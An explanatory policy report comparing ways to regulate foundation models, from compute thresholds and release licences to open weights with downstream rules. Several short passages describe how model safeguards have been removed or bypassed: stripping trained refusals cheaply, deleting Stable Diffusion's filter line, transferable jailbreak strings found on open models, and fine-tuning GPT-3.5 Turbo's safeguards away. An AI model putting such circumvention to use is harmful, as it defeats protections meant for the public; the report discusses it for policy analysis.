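# Policy options for regulating foundation models: weight restrictions, deployment duties and content controls

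## What foundation models are and where rules can apply

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many of the programs that make pictures or video from a written description. European law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. A single foundation model can be used in thousands of products, so governments have taken an interest in the model as well as the products. They can regulate the chips that developers train on, the developers, the people who receive a copy of the model or use it through a service, or the images and text the model produces.

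The parties disagree about which of these points to regulate, and most have a stake in the outcome. Companies that sell access to closed models benefit from limits on releasing weights for free. Companies that release weights for free, or build products on them, benefit if the rules apply at other points. Chipmakers and cloud companies sell to both groups, so they prefer rules that shrink neither.

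### Training, weights and safeguards

A foundation model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A large model has many billions of weights, and training finds useful values for them. For a language model, the developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the network predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone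 with that file and the necessary hardware can run the model and change it.

Developers rarely stop at pre-training, because a pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the cost of pre-training. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. A chatbot company fine-tunes on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

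Distillation is a cheaper way to pass abilities from one model to another. The developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, without needing the teacher's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push the best models further, but it helps others catch up even when the teacher's owner has never released its weights.

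Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, can be part of the model itself or of the software and services around it. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights. Filters are separate software that screens what users type and what the model produces. Account monitoring is part of the service through which people use the model. Someone who downloads a model therefore gets the trained refusals, which further training can weaken, but can run the model without the filters or monitoring.

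### From hosted access to public weights

Developers have more release options than the "open" and "closed" categories often used in public debate. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Only the developer's own staff use a fully closed model, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released publicly may still fall under the EU's AI Act.

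With a hosted model, users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), while the provider keeps the weights. The provider can therefore log requests, block some of them, fix a fault for every user at once and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with naming this arrangement "structured access", in which the developer can enforce use policies, monitor use and revoke access (*MAIAM*, 2026). Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights.

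With gated download, the developer gives the weights to applicants it has approved, usually under a licence. It can turn applicants away, sue over a breach of the licence or withhold the next version. Once a recipient has the file, the developer cannot see what they do with it on a private machine, force an update or switch the copy off, and the recipient can pass the file on.

At the next level are open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Most of what people call "open-source AI" is open-weight. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, distinguish this from fully open release, in which the developer also publishes the training data, code and documentation. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with downloadable weights, a restrictive licence and no training code. Fuller release makes a model easier to study and rebuild, but the developer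 gives up little further control, having lost most of it once the weights were first downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere.

### One model from chips to platform

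A company that wants to train a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the scale of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, first needs chips. A government can restrict chip exports or require cloud companies to find out who is renting chips in bulk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare these checks to the ones banks use against money laundering, and add that the AI Act gives no clear legal authority for such customer checks. Rules on chips apply before there is a model to misuse, but they affect harmless and risky systems alike, since the same chips can train a translation system or a tool for finding software flaws.

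The next stage is training, when a law can require the company to tell a regulator about a large run. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins, developers know with reasonable certainty that a model will cross a compute threshold. A notice at that stage gives the regulator time to prepare but little to examine.

Once training ends and the company has the weights, a government can ask for tests before release, require protection against theft, or limit who may receive the weights. In the United States, such measures are largely voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that it does not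 authorise mandatory licensing. Protection against theft matters because a stolen model is in effect an open-weight model without a licence. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

The company must then decide how people will access the model. If it hosts the model itself, a rule can require it to identify customers or monitor for misuse. If it publishes the weights, model repositories and cloud companies can host the model too, as can people with their own computers, whom a regulator can hardly supervise.

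If another firm builds a hiring tool on the model, rules on applications bind that firm because of what the tool does, regardless of which model it uses. The EU's duties for high-risk uses work this way. They have been delayed and will apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing. Rules on applications suit businesses that operate openly, but not fraudsters, who do not register their products.

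Foundation models also produce synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered. Rules on content can require the maker of a generator to add a watermark or provenance metadata to its output. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that software can detect, while provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how it was made and edited. People can alter or remove either. The law can also require social networks to label synthetic media or take it down. This duty covers output from any model, including foreign models and those whose developers ignored every earlier rule, but it applies only after someone has posted the material.

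| Point | Possible measure | Who is regulated | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls, customer checks | Chipmakers, cloud companies | Large training runs, before they begin |
| Training | Notice to a regulator | Developers | Large models, before anyone uses them |
| Weights | Testing, security, limits on download | Developers | All later uses, until a copy becomes public |
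| Hosting | Customer identification, monitoring, takedown | Model services and repositories | Users of that service, not private copies |
| Application | Duties tied to risky uses | Firms that build or deploy products | Known products, whatever the model |
| Content | Watermarks, provenance metadata | Makers of generators | Output of tools that comply |
| Platform | Labels, removal | Social networks and similar sites | Posts from any source, once they are up |

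### Training compute as a threshold

Some of these rules are meant only for the most powerful models, so lawmakers need a way to identify those models. They usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written as FLOP, for "floating-point operations". According to Erben and colleagues, this is because developers can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can in principle check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with cost, so the burden falls on companies with large budgets. More compute has also generally meant more capable models.

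The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives a short formula that works for many language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from what happens to each token. Running it forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to correct the weights takes about four more. For the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

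6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

A second method, based on the hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. Meta used 16,384 of these chips for its larger Llama 3.1 405B. At half their peak speed, that many chips would perform 6.3 × 10^24 operations in about nine days.

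The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The example model reaches 63% of that threshold. The European Commission allows estimates an error of 30%, which would still leave the model below the threshold. With the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train on almost 24 trillion tokens to cross it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, likewise places Llama 3 70B just under 10^25.

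American measures have used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. It appeared in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which is no longer in force, and in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule since abandoned. California's 2025 frontier AI law also uses it. The example reaches about 6% of this threshold.

### Where compute and danger part ways

These thresholds measure the effort put into a model, which is only loosely linked to how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding better data and methods, so the compute needed for a given ability falls each year, and models just under a fixed threshold become more capable over time. This is a reason to lower the threshold. But developers also keep building bigger models, and regulators have limited staff. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 in a list that runs to about mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the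 AI governance research centre GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on frontier models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to any update.

Late training can matter more than its share of total training compute suggests. In Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, one stage of tuning on human-style preferences took about 5 × 10^20 operations, or one part in 80,000 of the original training, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The average gain is small, but Erben and colleagues caution that such techniques can strongly improve particular skills, possibly the ones a regulator cares about. Users can also use more compute when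 running a model, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training needs only 10^24 when the model has this extra compute during use.

Distillation is another gap in the EU's rules for counting compute. The European Commission tells developers to count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but they need not count the compute that trained a distillation teacher. A developer can therefore give a student model much of an expensive teacher's ability and report only the student's own modest total. Nobody independently checks these totals either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has a technical means of confirming that reported compute is accurate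 or that developers have disclosed every run.

The mismatch between training compute and harm is clearest for image generators. One of the European Commission's examples is an image generator with a billion parameters, trained with about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the EU threshold. Epoch AI found no image model above that threshold. Yet image generators have been used to cause some of the best-documented harms, including sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concluded that licensing compute-heavy models would miss the models that cause this harm.

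*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. One of the two replacements under discussion in 2026 is in the June executive order, which drops compute and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. These tests measure the danger more directly than compute does, at least for cyberattacks, but they require a model to test, so they cannot give a warning as early as a compute estimate can.

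The other candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Unlike a count of operations, it would reflect better training methods, which may be arriving fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer pointed out in reply (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against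 a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the gap largely to reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss would give developers a reason to do more of their training through reinforcement learning.

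## The case for restricting the release of weights

One position is that once a government has identified the most capable models, their developers should keep the weights private until tests show that people could not misuse them to cause extreme harm, meaning serious physical harm or disruption to the basic functions of society. Less capable models would stay open.

Few people argue for a general ban on open weights. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that his company, Anthropic, had never advocated one, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But Anthropic and OpenAI have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and closed-model companies stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser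 David Sacks, say this could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies. Most of the detailed proposals come from academics and non-profit researchers, though a company that publishes its own weights helped write one.

### A release cannot be undone

A developer cannot recall published weights or make anyone adopt a corrected version. Seger and colleagues add in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that users may have good reason to refuse an update. An ordinary software update usually benefits the user, for example by protecting them from hackers, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, and people who want that ability will keep the old version.

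A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Waiting needlessly therefore loses some months of benefit, whereas releasing too early is a permanent mistake. Supporters of open weights accept that release is hard to undo. In an open letter opposing prohibition, Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

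Users can also remove the safeguards. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came with a filter that anyone could disable by deleting one line of code. Refusals trained into a model are harder to remove, but Toh and Jain report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that researchers removed them from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Safeguards that better resist removal are still at an early stage. A developer's safety tests therefore reveal little about the versions other people make from the published model.

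Publishing one model's weights can also help people bypass the safeguards of other models. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.

### When attack is faster than defence

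Publication can help defenders more than attackers. To judge which side gains, Seger and colleagues use questions from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. The questions are whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway, whether it can use the knowledge, and how hard it is for defenders to find a fix and get it to everyone. By these criteria, publishing a flaw in ordinary software favors defenders. Attackers would probably have found the flaw themselves, programmers can usually repair it completely, and automatic updates deliver the repair.

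Biological attacks appear harder to defend against than to carry out. Developing a new virus might cost around $100,000, and a vaccine against it more than $1 billion, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Health services must then deliver the vaccine, while the virus spreads by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. This evidence is weak for such an important claim. Both cost figures are rough, and an attacker with $100,000 still needs laboratory skill and can easily fail.

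Past bioterrorism attacks have mostly failed. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed no one. He would rather wait than restrict weights now, because he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks a small attack will therefore probably come before a large one, and that governments will react strongly to it.

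Alexander also gives what he considers the best reply, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in between. Another reply is that a ban passed after the first attack would not delete the models people had already downloaded, including the one the attacker used. Waiting for a warning makes more sense for hacking, where attacks happen every day and most do limited damage.

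### From staged release to access tiers

OpenAI tried a mild form of restriction in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. Four years later, Seger and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to open-source, at least at first. They did not make this claim about any existing model, and they accepted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits until then. They asked developers to assess the risks before publishing and consider other ways of sharing a model, and wanted governments to enforce this where the stakes were high enough.

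By 2025, developers were making inconsistent decisions about releasing much more capable models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two of these models. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as carrying a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights were public, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, so the comparison does not show that R1 was as dangerous, but nobody was required to check whether it was before DeepSeek released it.

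One company's caution can achieve little if its competitors don't match it. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, for more safety testing. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. The paper proposes common standards that would set stricter conditions for releasing more capable models.

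Toh and Jain's 2026 proposal divides models into three tiers. Models for teaching would have limited capabilities and open weights. Models for research and business could be open or gated, and users would have to register and identify themselves as capability rose. Developers would not publish the weights of frontier models, and only vetted organisations could use these models, with a record of each use.

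Tse and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, propose a voluntary framework that covers only open-weight models near the frontier. It sets stricter capability triggers for these models than for closed ones, because developers cannot rely on monitoring or account controls after release. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open weights, which makes its support for stricter triggers somewhat more credible. The framework does not treat open release as adding to the risk of humans losing control of AI, because Tse and colleagues find no substantial evidence that it does.

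### How a release licence would work

Under a release licence, a developer would need permission before publishing the weights of certain models. The proposals leave many details open, but together they form a workable procedure.

The law must first define which models need a licence. Toh and Jain would use training compute only as a first filter and assign models to the top tier based on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They would also consider a model's autonomy, its field and the developer's declared use, and place it in the highest tier that any of these indicated. This could catch small specialised models that a compute threshold misses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery AI system to generate 40,000 potentially toxic molecules within six hours.

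The next step is testing, which needs to include altering the model because an attacker will probably do the same. Seger and colleagues want testers to be able to fine-tune the model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer can run the first tests, but if it also picks the outside assessors, it may pick friendly ones. Özcan and colleagues would have government AI safety institutes work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set the thresholds and test methods. Intelligence agencies could add classified knowledge of real threats.

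Developers, regulators or an independent body could decide which models to restrict. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but nobody checks the result. Regulators can write thresholds into law, which has more authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies models against published criteria. In the United States, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The US government's voluntary reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He wants Congress to make the reviews mandatory and extend them to open-weight models.

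If a model fails, the licensing body has several options short of a ban:

| Option | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The developer keeps the weights private for a set period while testing continues | Users lose months of benefit |
| Staged release | The developer offers hosted access first and watches for misuse | Misusers may wait for the weights |
| Defenders first | Selected security teams get the model before the public does | They may not finish their defences in time |
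| Gated download | Approved researchers receive the weights under contract | One recipient can leak them to everyone |
| Sandbox | Researchers experiment on controlled machines and cannot copy the weights | Someone must pay to build and supervise it |
| Hosted access only | The provider keeps the weights | Users depend on the provider |

Özcan and colleagues cite dbGaP, a US database of genetic studies, and the UK Biobank as examples for gated download. Both give sensitive data only to trusted researchers and require them to meet security standards. A refusal to release weights could also be temporary. Seger and colleagues expect that some models will become safe to publish as societies build better defences.

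Governments could instead make developers liable for harm their models cause. Liability is more flexible and generally less burdensome, but a victim would struggle to prove that the developer caused the harm when a criminal carried it out. Liability also applies only after the harm, when the weights are already public. Seger and colleagues see it as a complement to licensing, which costs more to comply with and which large companies may influence to their advantage.

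### Keeping restricted weights secure

A licence achieves little if someone can steal the model's weights. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case, and the weights leaked to the public within about a week. Seger and colleagues warned at the time that such leaks would be frequent, because the files were usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and people could share them without leaving a trace.

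Restricting release therefore also requires a duty to protect the weights. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under a gated download, the same duty would have to cover every recipient, since a university laboratory is usually easier to break into than a large company's data centre. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights stay in one place. None of these measures prevents distillation, in which someone trains another model on the original's outputs.

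### What waiting is worth

The case for delaying release depends on how much benefit is lost during testing, how likely testing is to reveal a harm, and how large that harm would be. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model brings a benefit of 1 a month, and that six months of testing has a 5% chance of revealing a harm of 200, in which case the developer would keep the weights private. Waiting forgoes a benefit of 6 but avoids an expected harm of 10 (5% of 200), so the developer should wait.

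Waiting can be better even if immediate release looks worthwhile. If the benefit lasts five years, and the figure of 200 already accounts for the benefit lost by keeping a harmful model private, immediate release is worth about 47 on average and waiting about 51. Economists call the chance to decide later a "real option". *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on companies adopting AI, gives the general rule that a positive expected return is not enough to justify an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff.

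Now suppose that an equivalent model appears elsewhere with probability q, so that the harm happens anyway. Waiting then saves only 10(1 − q), and it pays if:

10(1 − q) > 6, which means q < 0.4

Other assumptions matter as much:

| Assumption | Waiting saves | Waiting costs | Does waiting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, q = 0 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| q = 0.4 | 6 | 6 | Break-even |
| Tests find only half of the harms | 5 | 6 | No |
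| The developer can withdraw the model after a quarter of the harm | 2.5 | 6 | No |
| The harm is 2,000 | 100 | 6 | Yes, if q is below 0.94 |

The case for delaying release depends heavily on the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. If the developer can withdraw the model, as it can with hosted access, delay is no longer worthwhile. The case also depends on tests that find most of the dangers. If the possible harm is as large as a pandemic, delay can be worthwhile even when a substitute model is likely to appear. The case is weaker for hacking, because the harm is usually smaller and substitutes arrive quickly. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

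The example also treats the harm from waiting as fixed. If a substitute that everyone can use appears on the first day, waiting neither causes nor prevents harm. Waiting does the most harm when attackers get a substitute and ordinary users do not, for instance because the attackers stole it.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups take to find a substitute for a restricted model. Its baseline uses assumed, not measured, averages of about 1.05 years for well-resourced attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. On those assumptions, the attackers have a 38% chance of finding a substitute within six months, just under the 40% threshold. Within a year, the chance is 61% for these attackers and 50% for defenders. For opportunists with little money or skill, it could be close to zero.

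Restriction would therefore do most to stop opportunists, and it would delay defenders more than the strongest attackers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is likely to cause harm. The largest open-weight models need so much hardware and expertise that, in the view of Tse and colleagues, the added risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors, whom restriction would delay least.

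Giving defenders the model first could improve the trade, but they would have to put their protections in place before attackers found a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, the chance of this works out as:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. If defenders take six months on average (μ = 2) and λ is Commey's 0.95, a six-month head start succeeds about 52% of the time. A longer head start cannot raise the chance above 68%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. Helping defenders work faster can therefore raise the chance of success more than lengthening the head start.

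### Does restriction move the risk elsewhere?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction may displace risk instead of reducing it. If people cannot get open weights and have no supervised alternative, he expects them to use AI through informal channels, rely more on foreign cloud companies and turn to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of how people use AI. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips past US export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

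Gomes also argues that restricting weights misses the real weakness, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too. Researchers weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service using ten examples, for less than $0.20.

Both points have merit, but neither refutes the case for tiers. The evidence of displacement concerns chips and office software, and it shows that some people evade restrictions, not that restrictions fail to reduce the total risk. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked, but Toh and Jain reply that the provider of a hosted model can detect such an attack and cut off the user. Gomes himself expects less displacement if governments combine restriction with monitored cloud services and subsidised access. The tiered proposals are close to this combination, so his objection applies mainly to a ban with no alternative.

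He himself prefers to keep weights open and build controls into AI chips, which could record large training runs and check in regularly with an authority. He accepts that existing chips would lack these controls for years. One of his proposed rules would also tie the most capable models to approved machines to prevent unauthorised copying. That seems to rule out downloading such a model and running it freely, so his plan would also restrict weights at the frontier.

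The objection is strongest where developers or users are outside the regulator's reach. If a country restricts weights while others do not, it bears the drawbacks of waiting while q stays high. To address this, MacCarthy proposes that the United States require safety reviews for every model sold there and cooperate with China on the worst risks. Restrictions create a different problem for countries with little computing power. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and for many of the others, downloading weights is the main way to get AI they can control themselves. Under a tiered system they could still download less capable models, but Özcan and colleagues accept that the strictest tier could leave most of the world without access to the models in it.

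## The case for open weights with rules on use

Supporters of open weights want governments to allow publication and regulate how people use the models. They argue that licensing would sacrifice benefits, that nobody has shown how much danger most releases add, and that an offender usually has to take some other step at which the law can intervene.

### Power, research and privacy

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton set out an early version of this position in a December 2023 Stanford HAI brief. They argued that open foundation models counter market concentration, speed up innovation and make AI more transparent. A small business can choose among several open models, which are often cheaper than closed ones, and adapt one to its needs. Outsiders can examine an open model closely, especially if the developer also publishes the training data.

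One argument for open weights is that they limit the power of model providers. A customer who has the weights can move the same model to another host or run it in-house. The provider of a hosted model sets the price, decides who may use the model and can withdraw it. If a few companies own all the capable models, they have this power over every business that depends on one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that this concentration raises the risk of regulatory capture.

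Running a model locally also protects privacy, since a hospital or bank does not have to send its records to another company. It avoids the delay of contacting a distant data centre, which may be only a few tens of milliseconds but can matter for a car or a rescue drone. These machines also have to keep working when the connection fails.

### Stopping harm further down the chain

Bommasani's group asked policymakers to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. If someone could get the same help from a search engine or a closed model, withholding the weights prevents little. In 2023 the group found limited evidence of marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, but stronger evidence for abusive sexual images.

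A model's output rarely does harm by itself. A phishing email has to reach an inbox, a weapon requires materials, and a fake video needs an audience. Governments can therefore regulate the materials, and email providers and social networks can filter what passes through them. These measures work no matter which model the offender used, or whether they used one at all.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) applies the legal-economics idea of the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Stout thinks this is often the company that provides access to a model, because it can see new accounts, payments and patterns of use. This holds for hosted models, including open ones on a cloud company's servers, but nobody monitors a copy on a private machine. For private copies, email services, suppliers or social networks have to prevent the harm.

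Bommasani's group also warned about rules that look neutral but mainly burden open developers. For example, a law could make all developers liable for what people generate with their models, including modified versions. A closed developer can block a user who causes trouble, but an open developer would be liable for changes strangers made. A supporter of liability could reply that this is fair because the open developer chose to give up the means of preventing the harm.

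### The NTIA report of 2024

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the US Commerce Department to study the question. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for communications policy, gathered 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It compared three options in the chapter that begins with *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*:

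| Option | Main arguments for | Main arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the weights of some models | Criminals and rival states would find it harder to build on them | Research would suffer, investment could move abroad, and other countries might keep publishing |
| Monitor and prepare to respond | The government could target specific risks and keep the benefits of openness | Monitoring costs money, burdens small companies and could expose trade secrets |
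| Accept or promote openness | Developers would face the least burden, and small firms and academics would gain access | The government would know less about emerging dangers and have fewer ways to respond |

NTIA chose monitoring after finding too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the overview of its advice, recommends that the government not restrict weights "at this time" but keep the option for certain classes of model.

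The monitoring would have three steps. Officials would first collect evidence through research and audits, which could be compulsory where appropriate. They would pay special attention to closed models ahead of the open ones, since these indicate what open models will soon be able to do. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each sign and list possible responses. In NTIA's example, the risk is that AI lets more people build a weapon, and officials track the knowledge and materials such a person would still need.

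Next, officials would evaluate the evidence and measure what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open ones. Finally, they would act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. They could restrict weights, but NTIA expected that the most effective measures would often be downstream, such as controls on dangerous materials or better filters against phishing.

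NTIA's finding covered the models of mid-2024, and the agency acknowledged that its report gave little insight into future releases. The finding is a weak basis for claiming in 2026 that the evidence still does not justify restrictions.

### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, with the US government threatening action over Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let an organisation pay for a frontier model only for problems that need one, and that competition among model makers, cloud providers and chipmakers lowers prices. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because these models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

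The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed banning them. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing, datasets and testing tools that start-ups and researchers could share. They also wanted narrow legal remedies for the unlawful extraction of value from closed models, but opposed general limits on distillation.

The security argument for open weights relies on a comparison with open-source software, where many programmers can read the code and find its flaws. In *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, the commentator Wang Zhiyuan objects to this comparison. Nobody can read billions of weights line by line, as a programmer can read source code. Outsiders can test an open model more freely than a closed one, but testing can miss a rare fault that reading code might reveal.

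Most of the best-known signatories had money at stake. Lü Qian sets out their interests in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026), for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and in March it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also sells cloud computing to people who run open models. Meta's free models undercut its rivals' subscriptions. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fund start-ups that cannot afford to train large models, and led the creation of a lobby group, the American Innovators Network, which signed separately.

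OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the letter at first, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, described them as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. According to Lü, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at valuations near $1 trillion, which rested on selling access to closed models. But OpenAI and Google later signed, as did Amazon. *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft counted more than 270 signatory organisations by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position three days after the letter, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development*. The later signatures make it harder to explain the dispute by business model alone, though the letter does not commit anyone to publishing a model.

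### Adoption and price

The signatories mostly assert the economic benefits of open weights, but adoption is easier to measure. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded these models 2.04 billion times, six times the total a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion downloads and American ones for 723 million. In February 2026, 70% of new fine-tuned and adapted versions were built on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023.

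Download counts are a rough measure of use. Bots and automated software tests inflate them, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers adds only one download. Lambert and Brand also advocate for open models, and their report grew out of a project to encourage investment in them. But they found that other measures of use followed the same trends.

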